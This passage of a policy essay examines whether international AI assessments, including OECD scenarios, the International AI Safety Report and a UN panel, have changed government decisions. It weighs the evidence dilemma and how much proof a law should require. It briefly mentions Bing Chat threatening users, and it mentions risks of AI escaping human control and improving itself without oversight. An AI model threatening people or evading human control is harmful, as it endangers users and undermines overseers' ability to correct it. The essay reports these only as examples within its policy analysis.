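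The tenfold figure applies to the length of tasks, and doesn't mean AI becomes ten times more useful or dangerous in a year. A year-old study of how doctors use AI may still be relevant to a government deciding how to regulate it in hospitals, but a year-old assessment of whether AI can carry out a cyberattack is much more likely to be wrong.

### Is it enough to call every scenario plausible?

Calling all four OECD scenarios plausible was honest in early 2026, because Hobbs and colleagues had no evidence that could rule any of them out. Precise probabilities might have given readers false confidence. Presenting several scenarios also encourages officials to prepare for outcomes they consider unlikely. The events of 2026 support this approach, since a government that had planned only for the middle of the OECD's range would have underestimated AI progress in software and mathematics.

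But planners need some idea of the odds. Suppose a ministry could spend £10 million on preparations that would save £200 million if progress accelerates and nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of acceleration is above 5%, and the ministry can't tell from the word "plausible" whether it is. Without guidance, some officials will treat four scenarios as equally likely, and others will pick the one that suits their existing plans.

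Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, who assigned probabilities to three scenarios similar to the OECD's. The OECD could have asked its own experts to do the same and published every answer.

The broad range also makes the scenarios hard to prove wrong. A plateau in 2029 would fit one of them and human-level AI in 2030 would fit another, and the OECD allows for switches between them. The Government Office for Science goes further and expects the real future to contain elements of all five of its scenarios. That is sensible for a planning exercise, but it means almost no outcome would count against them.

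The OECD could fix much of this by publishing the horizons it expects under each scenario for the years before 2030. After only 15 months, the three scenarios in which horizons grow are too close together for METR's measurements to separate reliably. Starting from GPT-5's result, the horizon would reach about 25 hours by July 2028 if progress slows, 73 if it continues and 220 if it accelerates. Each figure is about three times the one before, which is more than the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered, so a measurement that year could show which path AI had followed in software, two years before the scenarios end.

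## What the reports have changed

AI assessments could make a difference in at least four ways. Lawmakers could adopt their vocabulary, officials could act on their findings, experts could disagree less, and more countries could join the discussion. There is some evidence of a shared vocabulary and wider participation, but very little evidence that any government has decided anything differently because of a report.

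A mention in an official document is weak evidence of a report's influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Love, who analysed 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment, and they often cited comments that they then rejected. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Governments at a summit have a similar reason to praise a scientific report, because praise makes a declaration look well founded without committing them to anything.

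### Vocabulary

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the clearest case of shared vocabulary in law, and both the EU and the US adopted it in some form. But it came from the OECD's AI Principles, not from an assessment.

The International AI Safety Report's terms have spread mainly through documents that explain or advise. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, used the report's three groups of risks to brief companies' lawyers on the 2026 edition. It predicted that regulators would treat the report's evidence as a reference point, but gave no example of a regulator doing so.

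When the UN panel released its report in July 2026, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said that decision makers now had a shared scientific language (UN News, *‘The science is here’*). Four months later, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to use common terminology and comparable tests (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, Xinhua).

### Laws and summits

California is the best place to look for the Safety Report's influence on law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his demand for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, cited the Safety Report and its three groups of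 risks. Weeks later, state senator Scott Wiener added transparency requirements to a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

The Californian experts clearly influenced the law, because Wiener changed the bill to reflect their advice. The Safety Report's influence is much less certain. It was one of many sources, and it recommends no policies, so the idea of transparency rules must have come from elsewhere.

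In Britain, the Government Office for Science's scenarios for 2030 cite the Safety Report. That could affect a later decision, but it isn't one.

It is hard to find a summit decision that depended on an assessment:

- **Seoul, May 2024:** 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The interim Safety Report had come out only days earlier, so the companies had probably settled most of the text by then.
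- **Paris, February 2025:** The UK and the US refused to sign the declaration, although both had taken part in the first full report. Access to the same evidence did not lead to agreement on a political text.
- **New Delhi, February 2026:** Guterres told the summit that countries could align their technical baselines with guidance from the UN panel, according to UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). The General Assembly had appointed the panel's members about a week earlier, and they had not yet met. Guterres was therefore relying on the panel's status, not on anything it had found.

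An assessment would have far more power if a treaty gave it legal effect. Finke cites a proposal to limit AI development until scientists reach an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligent AI work. Finke expects developers to work hard to satisfy any such condition, whatever its purpose. Scientists writing such an assessment would face much stronger pressure than the Safety Report's writers do now.

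### Expert disagreement

There is almost no evidence that the reports have made experts disagree less. At the launch of the UN report, panel co-chair Maria Ressa said that members had evident differences but found a shared language in the science, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). The 2026 Safety Report also described a high degree of convergence. But the contributors to both reports had agreed to produce a joint text, and nobody has published surveys of their views before and after they wrote it.

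Forecasts in the wider field have changed, but the largest shift in the AI Impacts surveys came in 2023, before the first Safety Report was published.

### Participation by more countries

More countries now take part in international discussions on AI. Guterres said in a UN News article republished by allAfrica (2026) that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 had never joined a discussion on AI before. But governments created the dialogue and the scientific panel at the same time, and most countries would presumably have come even without a report to discuss.

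Political attention to AI has grown too. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). ChatGPT and its successors are much more likely to have caused this increase than any assessment.

Attending a meeting also does not give a country the means to act on what it hears. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the UN report. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said small states often have no chance to share their views on rules that affect them.

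The strongest evidence that the UN panel has affected participation may come from its less prominent work. On 22 November it released a brief on building AI capacity, which describes the value of testing AI systems in a country's own languages. AI models still perform far worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. A government could use that finding to decide what to test, even without its own experts to discover the problem.

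### What the American withdrawal shows

The US supported the first full Safety Report but declined to back the second, and it voted against appointing the UN panel. Bommasani shows the change in its attitude by contrasting speeches by two American vice presidents. At the 2023 summit in Britain, Kamala Harris wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In Paris in February 2025, less than two weeks after the first full report came out, J.D. Vance said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." Between the two speeches, researchers had gathered more evidence of risk, but American voters had also elected a new government with different priorities.

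The new government may still accept evidence in principle. Tran and colleagues point out that President Biden told agencies in a 2021 memorandum to use the best available science, and that President Trump withdrew the memorandum but later issued an order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science". Both presidents said that evidence should guide policy, though they could still disagree about whose evidence to trust.

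The two sides of American politics rely on largely separate bodies of research. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Furnas and others, which looked at the science that congressional committees and think tanks use and found that only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides. An international report would have to overcome that division before it could give American politicians a common starting point.

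The withdrawal did not stop either report from appearing, and UN officials expected a senior American diplomat to attend a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026. But a shared assessment cannot make a government that withdraws treat the risks as a priority.

### The calls of November 2026

At the end of that summit, on 23 November, Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to develop it within a year, with credible and independent oversight. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot carry these out alone. Gill described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation.

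Guterres linked this plan to the UN panel. The next day he told the Security Council that the panel "gives all countries the same evidence to work from", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Some of his language closely matches the panel's subjects, but the panel makes no policy recommendations, so the framework cannot have come directly from its findings. Guterres had asked for common baselines in New Delhi before the panel first met, and in Barbados he also cited cyberattacks, technical outages and warnings from AI developers. He would probably have made a similar call without the panel, though it gave him a source that no single government or company controls.

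A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
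- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham hopes to conclude this "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

Neither international report appears in the announcement. Burnham relied on conversations with the heads of AI companies and on advice from Britain's AI Security Institute, which sent him a four-page letter dated 29 November. The letter said that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A recent cyberattack on the British pensions department, which Burnham believed was AI-assisted, made the subject more urgent.

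The Safety Report is indirectly connected to the letter, because the institute helps run the report's secretariat and its staff know the evidence well. But that evidence was a year old by then, and the letter was about the past few months. A short, well-timed letter from a trusted government body seems to have mattered more than the full assessment.

### The evidence dilemma

Burnham acted on advice from people who called themselves "highly uncertain". The Safety Report calls this kind of problem the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks and which safeguards work arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't help, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

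An invented example shows what the choice depends on. A government puts the chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous at 10%. A dangerous system would cause £5 billion of harm if nothing were done. The government can pay £300 million for a safeguard that prevents all harm from then on. Researchers will know in a year whether the system is dangerous. By then, without the safeguard, a dangerous system would have done a fifth of its harm if the harm builds up slowly, or four-fifths if it builds up quickly.

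The government could also spend £20 million on compulsory incident reporting, which would produce the answer in six months and halve the harm done in the meantime. The table shows the average cost of each choice.

| Choice | Harm builds up slowly | Harm builds up quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | £500 million | £500 million |
| Buy the safeguard now | £300 million | £300 million |
| Wait a year, then decide | £130 million | £430 million |
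| Require reporting, then decide after six months | £100 million | £250 million |

If harm builds up slowly, waiting a year costs 0.1 × (£1 billion + £300 million) = £130 million, because the government suffers the harm and buys the safeguard only if the danger is real. If harm builds up quickly, waiting costs £430 million by the same calculation, and acting at once is better.

The government therefore needs to know how fast the harm would arrive compared with the evidence. For AI, this depends partly on how fast capabilities will grow, which is one of the main questions experts disagree on. Reporting is the best choice in both columns, but only because it shortens the wait. If companies filed useless reports, reporting would only add £20 million to the cost of waiting.

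### How much evidence should a law require?

Casper and colleagues argue that demands for strong evidence can make evidence harder to get. If lawmakers reject disclosure rules because nobody has proved that the risks are serious, companies can withhold the information that might prove it. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.

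They also think the existing evidence is biased towards some risks. Researchers can test a model for openly offensive statements more easily than for subtle prejudice. A disaster that has never happened leaves no data, just as the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights gave little warning of the disaster on its tenth. Technology companies also employ or fund many of the people who study AI.

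Casper and colleagues point to industries that used scientific doubt to delay regulation. They print three unlabelled quotations calling for more evidence before governments act, which readers may find hard to tell apart. One is from a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper on climate change and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about SB 1047. The comparison is a good warning about motives, but it can't show that the letter was wrong. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence for catastrophic harm from AI in 2024 was much less direct.

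Other researchers want a higher standard of proof for some laws. Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in a 2024 article that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. The venture capitalist Martin Casado went further, opposing new rules until people understand how AI's risks differ from those of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues object that the 2024 article's proposed milestones are too vague, and that MIT's AI Risk Repository had arguably already met one of them, a taxonomy of risks. They also note that five of the article's authors had industry affiliations that it did not disclose.

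The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should help produce evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release, monitoring harm afterwards and protecting outside researchers. Casper and colleagues list 15 policy goals with a similar purpose and find that all seven jurisdictions they examined, including the EU, China and the US, could do more to meet them. California's SB 53 is one law that helps produce evidence in this way.

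Both groups could support a rule requiring companies to report incidents, because it is fairly cheap and a government can repeal it. They would be more likely to disagree about a ban or a compulsory delay, which could cost a great deal if the danger turned out to be small. Even with incident reporting, small developers may find the paperwork harder to manage than large ones do.

### Do assessments make speculative risks look established?

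Some critics worry that official reports give uncertain claims too much weight. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, argue that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there is no past data to check them against. They do not want governments to act on them. A report that discusses loss of control alongside fraud might lead a busy official to think the evidence for both is equally good.

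The presentation of the UN report gives this criticism some support. At its launch, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know," although the panel had listed several major questions it could not answer. Bengio said science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true, but a listener could easily take the lack of a guarantee as evidence that catastrophe is likely.

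Scientists' uncertainty can also be lost when politicians repeat their claims. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter to Burnham, says there are reasons automated AI research could slow down as well as speed up. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the institute remained "highly uncertain". But in the statement his office released, he said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" and did not mention that uncertainty.

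Confidence levels like the IPCC's would be a better remedy than leaving out speculative risks. A politician who dropped a confidence level would visibly change the claim, whereas readers might conclude that experts had dismissed the omitted risks. Bengio avoids policy recommendations because, he says, they would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its evidence. That reasoning applies equally to dramatic statements at a launch.

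### What the IPCC has achieved

Bommasani links the IPCC's reports closely to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emission targets for developed countries, and to the Paris Agreement of 2015. But reports and agreements can both result from the same political pressure, so their timing alone does not show that one caused the other.

The effects of some climate reports are easier to trace. In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on global warming of 1.5°C, which governments had requested when they adopted the Paris Agreement. A week later, the British government asked its official climate advisers what the report meant for the country's targets. They recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June 2019. Britain might have adopted the target eventually anyway, but a formal request and written advice document the steps from the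 report to the law, and no AI report has a comparable record yet.

The same IPCC report also shows that a government may feel little obligation to stand by science it has approved. Two months after governments approved the report's summary line by line, the US, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it.

Mitchell, Clark and colleagues compared several such efforts in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006) and concluded that an assessment has influence when its potential users find it relevant to their decisions, scientifically credible and fair to their interests. Meetings between scientists and officials often mattered more than the finished document. By that standard, the Safety Report's advisory panel and the Geneva dialogue could matter more than how many people read either report. The IPCC has had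 nearly four decades to build these relationships, while the first AI assessment is less than three years old.

### How researchers could measure the effect

Nobody yet has a good measure of how much the AI reports have influenced governments, but researchers could start by searching laws, guidance, parliamentary papers and summit texts for references to the reports. They could use the method of Tran and colleagues, who collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Checked against human annotations of sentences containing citations, about 82% of the model's extractions were correct, and the model found about 90% of those it should have found.

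Counting references would only be the first part of a study. It would also need to:

1. **Choose the decisions first.** If researchers begin with documents that cite a report, they will miss the decisions it failed to affect.
2. **Compare drafts.** A bill that changed after a report came out is better evidence than one that only mentions the report in its introduction.
3. **Ask officials.** Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Interviews could reveal uses that leave no citation, although officials may exaggerate how much they rely on science.
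4. **Separate the report from its authors.** Bengio also advises governments and speaks in public, so a minister may have listened to him without reading either report.
5. **Find a comparison.** Researchers could check whether official documents on subjects that the 2026 Safety Report dropped, such as privacy, came to rely on older or weaker evidence, while those on subjects it kept, such as cyberattacks, did not.

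That comparison would be imperfect, because governments were becoming more worried about cyberattacks anyway, and the UN panel took up some of the dropped subjects. It would still be more informative than a list of citations. Researchers would need to start soon, while officials remember what they read and earlier drafts are still available.
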